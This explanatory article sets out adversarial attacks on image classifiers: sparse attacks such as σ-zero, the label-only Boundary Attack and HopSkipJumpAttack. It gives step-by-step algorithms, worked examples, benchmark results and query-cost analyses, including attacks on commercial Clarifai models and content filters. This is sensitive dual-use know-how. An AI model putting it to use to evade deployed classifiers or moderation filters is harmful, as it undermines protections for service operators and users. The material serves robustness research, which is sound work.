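On 1,000 traffic signs, the untargeted Taylor version raised the success rate from the older non-targeted JSMA's 91.4% to 96.9% and cut the average number of features changed from 20.7 to 15.9. It took 660 seconds, compared with 3,604 for the older attack. Even if every failed attempt ran for the full 56 steps, the new attack took only about a third fewer steps, too few to account for a fivefold difference in time. Combey and colleagues had to rewrite the older attack themselves, so differences in implementation may explain much of the rest. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed only 13.6 features on average, but took 260,751 seconds, or about three days.

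None of these repairs removes the pair search, and Combey and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't scale to large inputs.

### σ-zero

Finding the exact minimum under L0 is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the input size. Most successors to JSMA therefore look for an approximation that gradient descent can handle. σ-zero, the attack that Cinà and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the count of changed features with a smooth function:

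L̂₀(δ) = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

An unchanged feature adds 0 to this sum and a large change adds almost 1:

| Size of the change | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount added to the count | 0 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Unlike the true count, this function has a slope. It is steepest for changes of about 0.02 and almost flat near 1, so descent shrinks small changes and barely affects large ones. A smaller σ approximates the true count more closely but makes the function flatter for most changes.

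For an input with d features, the attack minimises

max(Z_y − highest other logit, 0) + [1 if the label is still correct] + L̂₀(δ)/d

within the box, where y is the correct class. The last term is always between 0 and 1, so an adversarial image scores at most 1 and any other image at least 1. While the label is correct, descent mainly reduces the logit gap. After the label changes, the first two terms are zero and descent reduces the count. If this restores the correct label, the logit gap takes over again. The attacker doesn't have to search for a constant c.

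The smooth count has a weakness of its own. Cinà and colleagues found that, used alone, it leads to tiny changes in every feature, each of which counts in full under the true L0 distance. σ-zero therefore also sets small changes to zero, using a threshold τ that adapts during the run. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
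2. Move δ against this gradient by the step size η, which starts at 1, and clip the features to their valid range.
3. Set to zero every change smaller than τ, which starts at 0.3.
4. Reduce η according to a fixed schedule.
5. Raise τ by 0.01·η if the image is adversarial, or lower it by the same amount if it is not.
6. Save δ if the image is adversarial and has fewer changed features than the best so far.

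In the first step, this amounts to a rough saliency map. The update is large enough to move the feature with the largest gradient across its whole range, and any feature whose gradient is less than 30% as large returns to its original value. Unlike JSMA, σ-zero can change hundreds of features at once and drop them later. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of features. The default run of 1,000 steps therefore takes 2,000 passes, many more than JSMA needs on a digit, but σ-zero avoids the pair search that makes JSMA impractical on photographs.

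### How σ-zero compares with other sparse attacks

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on 18 networks with the same settings throughout. The table compares its median number of changed features and average time per image with those of the L0 versions of FMN and BB. BB started from an image the network already misclassified. Each colour value in a pixel counts as a separate feature.

| Network | σ-zero | BB | FMN |
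|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained to resist L2 and L-infinity attacks | 16 (0.3 s) | 19 (0.8 s) | 29 (0.2 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained on adversarial examples and extra data | 11 (0.7 s) | 16 (4.7 s) | 26 (0.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist L1 attacks | 32 (0.4 s) | 34 (5.3 s) | 52 (0.2 s) |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 (1.2 s) | 7 (232 s) | 12 (0.7 s) |
| ImageNet, trained to resist L-infinity attacks | 23 (5.7 s) | 31 (178 s) | 58 (4.3 s) |

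BB comes close to σ-zero on several networks but takes minutes per photograph. It often failed when it had to find its own starting image, and succeeded on only 14.7% of images for the first CIFAR-10 network. An older attack that uses the L1 distance to keep changes sparse did much worse, changing a median of 90 features on one CIFAR-10 network and 800 on the other. All the rival attacks ran with default settings. BB improves a lot with tuning under L2, so part of σ-zero's lead may come from needing little tuning.

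Other attacks fix the number of features in advance and look for any adversarial image within that limit. With 100 features on the ordinary ImageNet network, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images, the better version of the gradient-based Sparse-PGD on 95.4%, and Sparse-RS on 89.3%. On the defended ImageNet network, the figures were 78.8%, 66.3% and 45.9%. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero did best in 17 of 18 configurations, with Sparse-PGD slightly ahead on one CIFAR-10 network. But their results also show σ-zero slightly behind Sparse-RS on the MNIST network with 24 pixels, at 98.1% against 98.9%, even though σ-zero had access to the gradients.

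These tests don't measure how far σ-zero improves on JSMA. They include neither JSMA nor Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, and they are all untargeted, while JSMA was built to reach a chosen class. Comparing averages from separate experiments would be unreliable, since the same JSMA code can succeed on 87% of attempts against one digit classifier and 97% against another.

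## How does the Boundary Attack work from labels alone?

The Boundary Attack starts from an input that already has a wrong label, often pure noise, and moves towards the original image while keeping the label wrong. Most gradient attacks instead start at the original and move away until the label changes. Brendel and colleagues present it as the first effective label-only attack that scales to deep networks and natural photographs.

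### A minimum-norm search without a penalty

The attack solves the minimum-norm form of the problem under the L2 distance. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) state the constraint for this form as "x + δ is adversarial" in *Foolbox*, which describes their Python library of attacks. This is a yes-or-no test, and the attacker decides what counts as adversarial.

The Boundary Attack proposes a random input slightly closer to the original, queries the model for its label, and moves there only if the label is still wrong. This procedure is called rejection sampling, and it requires no slopes. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead replaces the label test with a penalty f, which has a slope, and then has to search for the constant c that weights the penalty. The Boundary Attack needs neither f nor c because every input it keeps meets the constraint. An attacker who stops early therefore still has a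 working adversarial example, though its perturbation is larger than necessary.

### Where the search starts

For an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues start from random noise, drawing each pixel value uniformly from 0 to 255, and draw again if the model gives the noise the correct label. For a targeted attack, they start from an image that the model already assigns to the target class, such as a photograph of a Dalmatian if the attacker wants a cat picture labelled "Dalmatian".

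Noise is far from any photograph. The expected L2 distance between noise and a uniformly mid-grey 224 by 224 pixel colour image, with values scaled from 0 to 1, is about 112. By default, the current version of Foolbox starts the walk closer to the original, at a point it finds by mixing the original with more and more noise until the label changes.

### How the attack proposes a step

Let d be the current distance to the original. Two numbers control each step, a sideways step size s and an inward step size r (δ and ε in the original paper), both measured as fractions of d. Ideally, the attack would draw at random from all moves that have length s·d, reduce the distance by r·d and keep every pixel in its valid range. Sampling from exactly that set is difficult, so Brendel and colleagues approximate it:

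1. Draw a random number for each feature from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Scale the whole list to length s·d and add it to the current input.
2. Project the result onto the sphere of radius d around the original, by rescaling its difference from the original to length d. The input has now moved sideways, without getting closer or further away.
3. Move straight towards the original by r·d.

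As it runs, the attack clips any pixel value that falls outside the valid range. This can only bring the input closer to the original, because the original's pixel values are all within that range.

ARES, another library of attacks, removes the part of the random draw that points along the line to the original, so the first move is exactly perpendicular to that line. By Pythagoras, the new distance is d√(1 + s²), and multiplying the difference from the original by 1/√(1 + s²) puts the input back on the sphere. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) describes the same perpendicular version and notes that it favours no sideways direction over any other. Removing the part along the line hardly matters when there are many pixels, because in 150,528 dimensions a random move of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.0026 along any given line.

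The number of candidates per step also varies. The simplest version proposes one at a time. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, describes a version that draws several and keeps the adversarial one closest to the original. An older release of Foolbox, the authors' library, allows up to 25 trials per iteration, as documented in *Decision-based attacks*.

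### Two iterations with numbers

The curved two-pixel classifier used earlier for the gradient attacks illustrates the steps. Its gap is x₁x₂ − 0.12, the original image is (0.8, 0.6) with label A, and the nearest point on the decision boundary is 0.440 away. Suppose the walk has reached (0.36, 0.27), which has label B and lies 0.55 from the original. Let s = 0.2 and r = 0.1, which are both much larger than the usual starting values.

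The sideways move has length 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11. With two pixels there are only two perpendicular directions, and one of them raises the first pixel and lowers the second, giving (0.426, 0.182), which is 0.561 from the original. The attack then multiplies the difference from the original by 1/√1.04, which gives (0.433, 0.190) and restores the distance to 0.55. The label is still B, so the attack shrinks the difference by 10% and arrives at (0.470, 0.231). The label there is also B, so the attack keeps the point, which reduces the distance to 0.495.

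The table shows both directions for this iteration and the next one. The attacker sees only the labels, not the gaps.

| Current point | Direction | After the sideways step | After the inward step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.36, 0.27) | first pixel up, second down | gap −0.038, B | gap −0.011, B | keep |
| (0.36, 0.27) | first pixel down, second up | gap −0.010, B | gap +0.017, A | reject |
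| (0.470, 0.231) | first pixel up, second down | gap −0.025, B | gap +0.004, A | reject |
| (0.470, 0.231) | first pixel down, second up | gap +0.002, A | not tried | reject |

From the second point, neither direction works with these step sizes. Halving r to 0.05 makes the third row work, giving a point with a gap of −0.011 and a distance of 0.470. The attack therefore has to adjust its step sizes as it goes.

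The possible sideways directions form a full circle around the line to the original when an image has only three pixels. There are far more with 150,528 features, and the attack has no information about which ones are good until it tries them.

### Why half the sideways steps should succeed

Suppose the current input lies on the decision boundary and the boundary is flat nearby, but not perpendicular to the line to the original. If one sideways direction leads into the adversarial region, the opposite direction leads out of it, so a random direction succeeds about half the time. Projecting onto the sphere moves the candidate back towards the original by about d·s²/2, but this is negligible when s is small because it shrinks faster than the sideways step.

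A success rate far below half suggests that the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier work which found that adversarial regions are often cone-shaped. The Boundary Attack looks for sideways moves that lead deeper into the cone, which makes room for the next step towards the original image. In a narrow part of the cone, a long sideways step in almost any direction leaves the region.

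Brendel and colleagues therefore test the sideways step separately. They reduce s if the success rate is much lower than 50% and increase it if the rate is close to 50% or higher. They took the idea from trust-region methods, optimisers that take longer steps when a simple local model of the problem has proved accurate and shorter ones when it has not.

Inward steps of size r have their own success rate, and the angle of the boundary limits how large r can be. If the boundary is tilted by an angle θ from the sideways plane, the best sideways move of length ℓ makes room for an inward move of at most ℓ·tan θ. The tilt shrinks to zero as the walk approaches the nearest point on a smooth boundary, so r has to shrink too. Brendel and colleagues treat the attack as finished when r converges to zero.

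The 50% rule stops working at that nearest point. If the boundary is flat there, the sphere around the original touches it only there and otherwise lies entirely on the correctly labelled side, so every sideways step fails, however short.

Foolbox starts both step sizes at 0.01 and multiplies or divides them by 1.5. It stops when r falls below 10⁻⁷, which takes at least 29 reductions, or after 25,000 steps, far fewer than the published runs needed. A tiny r shows that the attack has stopped making progress, but a closer adversarial example may still exist. The current version of Foolbox omits an extra convergence check that the original code performed.

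The Boundary Attack in ARES is meant to lengthen its steps when more than 50% succeed and shorten them when fewer than 20% do. However, the published code computes the sideways move with a constant of 0.5 instead of the variable it adjusts. Every sideways step is therefore half the distance to the original, so the attack is probably much weaker than the one Brendel and colleagues tested.

### What can count as success?

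Because the attack only needs a yes-or-no answer, the attacker can use almost any definition of success. Rauber and colleagues list several that Foolbox supports, including a wrong label, a particular target label, and top-k misclassification, where the correct class is not among the model's k highest-ranked classes. Others require the probability of the correct class to fall below a threshold or that of a target class to rise above one. Checking these thresholds requires the model's probabilities, but the attack still receives only a yes or a no.

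The Boundary Attack has an advantage over gradient attacks when the criterion for success has no slope to follow. Brendel and colleagues give the example of word-error rates, which count the mistakes in a transcript. A speech attacker could require the error rate to exceed some value, but a tiny change to the sound usually leaves the transcript, and so the error rate, unchanged. A gradient attacker can't use that criterion directly and would need a smooth substitute, like the one Carlini and Wagner found for the label.

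The attacker must still find one input that meets the criterion before the walk can begin. This is trivial when any wrong label will do, and usually easy for a target class, since one correctly recognised picture of that class is enough. It could be much harder if very few inputs meet the criterion.

### How small are the perturbations?

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three gradient attacks on 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 250 images from ImageNet. Their score is the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of features, so a smaller score means a stronger attack. The last column uses the square roots of the scores to compare distances rather than squared distances.

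| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | Boundary Attack | Length compared with the best gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 28% longer |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% shorter |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 24% longer |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 15% longer |
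| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 12% longer |

An attacker who sees only labels and guesses directions at random can therefore get almost as close to the original image as one who reads the gradients, though on ResNet-50 this took about 1.2 million forward passes per image.

The Boundary Attack's lead over Carlini and Wagner's attack on the ImageNet networks is less significant than it looks, because Brendel and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with its default settings. Pintor and colleagues later found that it does much worse when it isn't tuned for each image. DeepFool, the tougher benchmark here, beat the Boundary Attack on all three networks. The scores are medians, so they don't show how badly an attack did on its worst images.

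The ImageNet perturbations are very small. Foolbox divides pixel values by their full range before measuring distances, as Rauber and colleagues explain. On that scale, a score of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ on a 224-by-224 colour image is an L2 distance of about 0.12. The typical change per colour value is about 0.0003, less than a tenth of one of the 255 steps in an ordinary pixel. Saving the picture as a normal image file would round most of these changes away, and the same is true for gradient attacks with similar scores. The tests measure how close the decision boundary is, but they don't show that an attacker could produce a working file to upload.

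In the targeted tests, the target for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image was the next class in the list. Each ImageNet image had a randomly chosen target class, which was the same for both attacks.

| Network | Carlini and Wagner | Boundary Attack | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.8 × 10⁻³ | 6.5 × 10⁻³ | 16% longer |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% longer |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 32% longer |

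When aiming for a particular class, the Boundary Attack needed larger changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack on all three networks, and the gap was largest on VGG-19. On that network, the median length of the change needed to reach a particular class, compared with any wrong class, was nearly six times as large for the Boundary Attack and about three times as large for Carlini and Wagner's.

The Boundary Attack never uses gradients, so gradient masking gives little protection against it, and it succeeded on networks trained with defensive distillation. Walking along the boundary also helps attackers who have gradients, as in the later attack by Brendel and Bethge.

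### Ten runs, two answers

The Boundary Attack follows a random walk, so each run could end at a different perturbation. To check this, Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on the same image. The runs ended at essentially two different perturbations, both at similar distances from the original image.

Two answers are expected because the problem is non-convex. If the original image in the curved two-pixel classifier is moved to (0.8, 0.8), the boundary has two nearest points, (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), both 0.632 away. Between them, the boundary bulges away from the original to a distance of 0.641. Once the walk is closer than 0.641 on one side, it can reach the other only by jumping over the bulge in a single step, and late in the run its steps are far too short for that. Random steps early in the run therefore determine which answer the attack returns.

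The similar distances are reassuring for anyone who wants to measure robustness with the attack, because the result hardly depended on where the walk began. But the check covers only one image, and all ten runs could still have missed a closer point that is hard to reach from a random start.

### The test on Clarifai

Brendel and colleagues attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one that recognises more than 500 brands and one that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. They could not see the models' parameters or training data. Clarifai returns confidence scores with the names it reports, but the team gave the attack only the name with the highest score. They cropped pictures with a clearly visible logo or face to 100 by 100 pixels and checked that the model recognised each one. The attack succeeded if it made the model report a different name or none at all.

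These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. For a few pictures, such as those with Shell and SAP logos, the scores were about 10⁻⁷, as in the laboratory tests. Most were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which corresponds to a typical change of 8 to 25 steps per colour value, roughly 100 to 300 times the typical change on ResNet-50. Brendel and colleagues acknowledge that the noise is slightly noticeable in some pictures, but say the original and altered versions are close to indistinguishable for most samples. That description seems generous at the upper end of the range, because noise of 25 steps is usually easy to see in a plain background.

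The paper does not explain why the perturbations were so much larger. Clarifai's models may be more robust, or the attack may have stopped before it converged, since every query went to a remote service. The paper shows five successful examples for each model, which is good evidence that the attack can work on a commercial system. It gives little evidence of how often the attack works, because it reports no success rate.

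## Why does the Boundary Attack need so many queries?

A random direction is almost useless in an image with 150,528 features, and the Boundary Attack gets only a yes or a no for each one it tries. Running the attack until it stops improving therefore takes about a million queries per photograph. But most of those queries achieve only the last small reductions in distance, and a few thousand can be enough to find a change that is hard to see.

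### The measured cost

Brendel and colleagues counted the passes through ResNet-50 that each attack needed and averaged them over 20 images. The last column of the table gives the median L2 distances from their larger test on 250 images, converted from the scores in the previous section.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | about 7 | 37 | 0.11 |
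| Carlini and Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 | 0.18 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 | 0.12 |

The Boundary Attack gets only one label from each query, whereas DeepFool gets 150,528 derivatives from a single backward pass, one for each input value. DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack with about 1/27,000 as many passes through the network. JSMA, which also uses derivatives, needs only about 50 passes for a typical digit.

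When the Boundary Attack targets a remote service, each forward pass is a query. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) mentions that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, 1.2 million queries for one image would take about 11 hours.

### Converging takes far longer than hiding the change

Brendel and colleagues also show one untargeted run at several points. The distances below assume a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and the last column gives the typical change to a colour value on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

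| Queries so far | L2 distance | Typical change, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 95 |
| 1,053 | 35 | 23 |
| 1,828 | 9.2 | 6 |
| 4,513 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 8,272 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 42,213 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| 200,667 | 0.43 | 0.3 |

After 4,513 queries, the typical change is less than three steps. The next 196,000 queries make it about ten times smaller, but few people could see the difference. The extra queries help measure how close the decision boundary is, but they do little for an attacker who only needs a picture that looks normal.

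Curves for 12 other images also fall steeply at the start, then have a long tail that can run past a million queries. Brendel and colleagues conclude that very few steps are enough for "almost imperceptible perturbations", but they did not test this on viewers.

Brendel and colleagues say that in their targeted run from a Dalmatian to a cat, people clearly recognise the cat and see no trace of the dog after about 10,000 queries, while the model still answers "Dalmatian". This is a weaker standard than an invisible change, and the pictured run continues to 416,094 queries. The attack did worse in targeted runs by Brunner and colleagues on 1,000 photographs, using Inception-v3. They counted a success when the L2 distance fell below 25.89, a typical change of about 13 steps per colour value on a 0–255 scale. The Boundary Attack met this loose limit on 3% of images after 1,000 queries, 25% after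 10,000 and 33% after 15,000.

### Why a random direction helps so little

A rough calculation explains the long tail. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance b from the original image, and the walk has reached a point on the boundary at distance r from that image. Let d be the number of features. In the previous section, d was the distance and r was a step size.

1. As in the previous section, the best sideways step of length ℓ makes room for an inward step of ℓ·tan θ, where θ is the tilt of the boundary. On a flat boundary, tan θ = √(r² − b²)/b.
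2. A random direction gets only a small share of that room. The squared components of a direction of length 1 add up to 1 over all d dimensions, so each one averages 1/d. The component along the best direction is therefore about z/√d, where z is a random number from the standard normal distribution.
3. The sideways step also takes the point away from the original, by about ℓ²/(2r) according to Pythagoras. The net gain is ℓ·z·tan θ/√d − ℓ²/(2r).
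4. This is largest when ℓ = r·z·tan θ/√d. The gain, as a fraction of the current distance, is then

relative progress ≈ z²(r² − b²)/(2b²d).

With 150,528 features, a direction with z = 1 reduces the distance by 0.001% at twice the smallest distance and by 0.00007% at 1.1 times the smallest distance. On a 784-pixel digit, a direction with the same z would reduce the distance by 192 times as much.

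When z is negative, the direction leads out of the adversarial region and the attacker gains nothing. This happens on half of all draws. Adding up the average progress on the other half gives the number of draws needed to get from very far away to distance r:

draws ≈ 2d·ln(r²/(r² − b²)).

| Distance reached | Draws, 784-pixel digit | Draws, 224 × 224 colour photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the minimum | 16 | 3,000 |
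| 2 times the minimum | 450 | 87,000 |
| 10% above the minimum | 2,700 | 530,000 |
| 1% above the minimum | 6,200 | 1.2 million |

The number of draws grows in proportion to the number of features. For the photograph, the attack uses more than half of its draws to reduce the distance from 10% to 1% above the minimum, because the tilt it exploits disappears as the walk approaches the minimum.

The measured 1.2 million passes are about eight times the 150,528 input values, which agrees with the last row. Estimating eight gradients from scores, one feature at a time, would take about as many queries. The close agreement with the last row is partly luck, because the published runs did not stop at a known 1% above the minimum, and stopping at 10% or 0.1% would change the estimate to 530,000 or 1.9 million. Still, the calculation makes a figure of this size unsurprising.

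Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) prove in *SurFree* that, for the same flat boundary, trying d − 1 mutually perpendicular directions and taking the best step in each leads exactly to the nearest point. The Boundary Attack draws each direction independently, so new directions partly repeat earlier ones. The same number of independent draws would leave the distance 26% above the minimum, even if the attacker could also step the opposite way whenever z was negative.

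### What the flat boundary leaves out

This calculation is an illustration, and real runs differ from it in several ways.

Real boundaries curve, so treating them as flat is an approximation. Maho and colleagues cite experimental evidence that the boundaries of deep networks are smooth and curve little, which supports the approximation near a given point. It is much safer at the end of the walk, where the boundary only has to be roughly flat over a distance of about 0.12, than at the start, where the walk is more than 100 away from the original.

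Near the end of the attack, a boundary that curves equally in every direction would take about as many draws as a flat one. A sharper bend steepens the tilt but also shortens the best step, and the two effects cancel. Uneven curvature slows the attack because the most sharply curved directions force the sideways steps to be short, so progress along the gentler ones takes many more draws.

In the formula, the best step length also depends on z, so it differs from draw to draw. The attacker doesn't know z and has to use one length for many draws. A sideways step twice as long as the best one gains nothing. The best length shrinks as the tilt disappears, from 0.45% of the distance at twice the minimum to 0.12% at 1.1 times the minimum (again for z = 1). The attacker can tell that the steps have become too long only when they fail.

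Chen and colleagues measured the early part of the run on 100 ImageNet photographs, also with a ResNet-50. The median distance was 36.86 after 1,000 queries, 31.95 after 5,000 and 2.71 after 20,000. If the smallest distance is about 0.12, as in the tests by Brendel and colleagues, the flat calculation gives about 0.5 after 20,000 draws. The measured distance was more than five times that, and the attack made hardly any progress between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Poorly adapted step sizes are a plausible cause, but Chen and colleagues do not test this.

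Brunner and colleagues replaced the adaptation rule in their version of the attack with one that shrinks both step sizes as failures accumulate and restores them after a success. They found this very effective early on, but after about 10,000 queries it wasted queries by returning to large steps too often.

Rejected proposals also waste queries. The Boundary Attack uses them to adjust its step sizes but not to choose a direction, although a failed step in one direction is evidence in favour of the opposite one. Chen and colleagues name these rejections as one source of the attack's inefficiency, and later label-only attacks save many queries by using this directional information.

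The difference between MNIST and ImageNet results is consistent with the dimension argument, but does not isolate the effect of dimension. After 20,000 queries on MNIST, the Boundary Attack's median distance was 1.50, almost the same as the 1.48 that Chen and colleagues reached with their more efficient attack. On ImageNet, their attack had not converged after 25,000 queries. They conjecture that the number of queries depends on the input dimension and the smoothness of the boundary. The two datasets differ in both, and the networks used were also different, so testing dimension alone would require running the same task at several resolutions.

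### How to read a query count

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) lists three quantities for judging such an attack: its success rate, the number of queries it needs and the size of its perturbations. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) points out that the Boundary Attack's success rate is close to 100% by construction, because the attack starts from an input that is already misclassified. The success rate is therefore informative only once the researcher has set a limit on the size of the perturbation.

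The number of queries a run needs depends on that limit. The untargeted run in the table above met an L2 limit of 10 within 1,828 queries and a limit of 1 within 42,213. For a limit of 0.5, the first recorded success is at 200,667 queries. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the same run would count as a success at a limit of 10 and a failure at a limit of 0.5.

Published query counts for the Boundary Attack also depend on how small the perturbation has to be. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) report a median of 4,555 queries on ResNet-50. They also write that the original attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. The 4,555 figure is for a median L2 distance of 10, about 80 times the distance that Brendel and colleagues reached with 1.2 million queries.

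Researchers use two main conventions to report query counts. *BlackboxBench* (2023) gives the distance that label-only attacks have reached at each of several query counts, which shows the whole course of a run. *ADBA* (2024) fixes a perturbation limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, then gives the success rate with the mean and median number of queries. An average can mislead without the success rate, because an attack that succeeds only on easy images can have a low average if failures are left out. Brunner and colleagues give no median for the ordinary Boundary Attack, since fewer than half of its runs met their limit.

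The stopping rule can also determine the number of queries. Foolbox's default limit of 25,000 steps allows 32 steps per feature for an MNIST digit, but only one step for every six features of a 224-by-224 colour photograph. In the flat calculation, 25,000 draws leave the photograph at 3.5 times the minimum distance, so a run that ends there has reached the step limit without converging. Foolbox also stops a run when the inward step falls below 10⁻⁷ of the distance. The typical best step shrinks to that size at about 1.5% above the minimum distance for the photograph, but at less than 0.01% above it for the digit.

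Differences in distance and stopping rule do not fully explain why results differ between papers. With the same attack and type of network, Debenedetti and colleagues reached a median distance of 10 in 4,555 queries, while Chen and colleagues were still at 31.95 after 5,000. The code may be responsible, since *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) describes the Foolbox version of the Boundary Attack as more efficient than the original. The choice of images and starting points could matter too.

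A total also treats all queries as equally costly. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for a system that filters harmful content, where an upload that the filter flags may get the attacker's account suspended. They propose the cost

total queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag.

Every Boundary Attack proposal that falls back into the original class counts as flagged. In one test, this happened to 3,843 of the 4,555 queries, or 84%. An attacker who pays a fixed fee per query would care about the total number of queries, while one who loses an account after a few flags would care almost entirely about the flagged ones.

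## How have later label-only attacks saved queries?

Later label-only attacks mostly work in one of two ways. Some estimate which way the decision boundary faces by averaging the labels of many small random probes. Others compare directions from the original image and keep the one along which the boundary is nearest. Both use failed queries to help choose a direction, whereas the Boundary Attack uses them only to adjust its step sizes.

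### Estimating the boundary's normal

HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), which Chen and colleagues published in 2019, estimates the normal to the decision boundary from labels alone. The normal is the direction perpendicular to the boundary at a given point, and an attacker who knew it would also know the best sideways step. The margin between the original class and its rival is zero on the boundary, so the label after a tiny step shows whether the margin rises or falls in that direction, but not how steeply.

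Let p be a point on the boundary, h a small probe length and u₁ to u_B random directions of length 1. Let φ(z) be +1 if the input z meets the attacker's goal and −1 if it does not. The estimate is

v = (1/B)·Σ φ(p + h·u_b)·u_b, summed over b = 1 to B.

Directions that lead into the adversarial region count as they are, and the others count in reverse. Iteration t of the attack works as follows:

1. Run a binary search along the line from the current adversarial image to the original, and stop just on the adversarial side of the boundary.
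2. Send 100√t probes from that point and compute v.
3. Move along v by the current distance to the original divided by √t. Halve the step until the result is adversarial.

For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, with d = 150,528 features, each binary search takes 26 queries. The first ten iterations take about 2,500 queries, nearly all of them probes. The attacker can send all of an iteration's probes together, which saves time if the service handles requests in parallel. An L-infinity version uses only the signs of v, so every pixel moves by the same amount.

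The curved two-pixel classifier from earlier sections shows one iteration. The original image is (0.8, 0.6), and the label is A where x₁x₂ − 0.12 is positive. Suppose the attack has reached (0.36, 0.27), which has label B. The binary search stops at about (0.4, 0.3), 0.5 from the original, and the attacker sends four probes:

| Probe direction | Label | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | (−1, 0) |
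| (0, 1) | A | (0, −1) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | B | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | B | (−0.6, −0.8) |

The sum is (−1, −2.6), or (−0.36, −0.93) as a unit vector. The true normal into the B region is (−0.6, −0.8), and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 0.96. If this is the fourth iteration, the step has length 0.5/√4 = 0.25 and leads to (0.31, 0.07), which has label B. A binary search from there finds the boundary at (0.48, 0.25), which is 0.475 from the original.

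### Uneven batches and the length of a probe

The binary search stops slightly inside the adversarial region, so more than half of the probes may come back adversarial. HSJA corrects for this by subtracting the average label φ̄ of the batch:

v = (1/(B − 1))·Σ (φ(p + h·u_b) − φ̄)·u_b.

Suppose 80 of 100 probes are adversarial, so φ̄ = 0.6. Each of the 80 now has a weight of 0.4, and each of the other 20 has a weight of −1.6, which is four times as large in magnitude. The expected direction stays the same, but the variance of the estimate drops by about 36%. Chen and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the variance whenever the expected label differs from zero by more than the order of 1/√B.

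The length of the probes matters too, because the boundary bends. If S is the margin and L limits how fast its gradient can change, the cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²h²d²/(8‖∇S‖²).

Setting h to the current distance divided by d keeps this bound from getting worse as the number of features grows, but it makes the probes extremely short. At a distance of 10 from the photograph, a typical probe changes each colour value by less than a ten-thousandth of a step on an ordinary pixel's 255-step scale. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would round almost all of that change away, so an attacker there needs longer probes, which increase the error from the bend.

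### How much averaging gains

In a space with many features, even a good estimate points mostly in the wrong direction. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for B mutually perpendicular probes:

average squared cosine with the true gradient = (1/d)·(1 + 2(B − 1)/π).

For the photograph, one random direction has an expected absolute cosine of about 0.002 with the normal. Averaging 100 probes raises the cosine to about 0.02, and averaging 10,000 raises it to about 0.2, which is still an angle of 78 degrees. When B probes are added together, their components along the normal grow in proportion to B, while the random components grow only as √B. A tenfold better cosine therefore takes a hundred times as many queries.

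In the flat-boundary calculation of the previous section, progress is proportional to the squared cosine. Even with a cosine of only 0.02, one step along the average of 100 probes makes progress in proportion to 64/d. A random walk that tried the same 100 directions one at a time would total 50/d if the attacker knew the best step length for each, but at most about 17/d with one fixed length for all of them. Averaging therefore makes nearly four times as much progress per probe as a random walk with the best fixed length, or about three times as much after counting the binary search.

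On 100 ImageNet photographs, HSJA reached a median L2 distance of 2.30 after 5,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000, while the Boundary Attack reached 2.71 after 20,000. Targeted attacks were much harder, with medians of 10.95 for HSJA and 40.92 for the Boundary Attack after 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that a targeted run can get stuck because it starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class.

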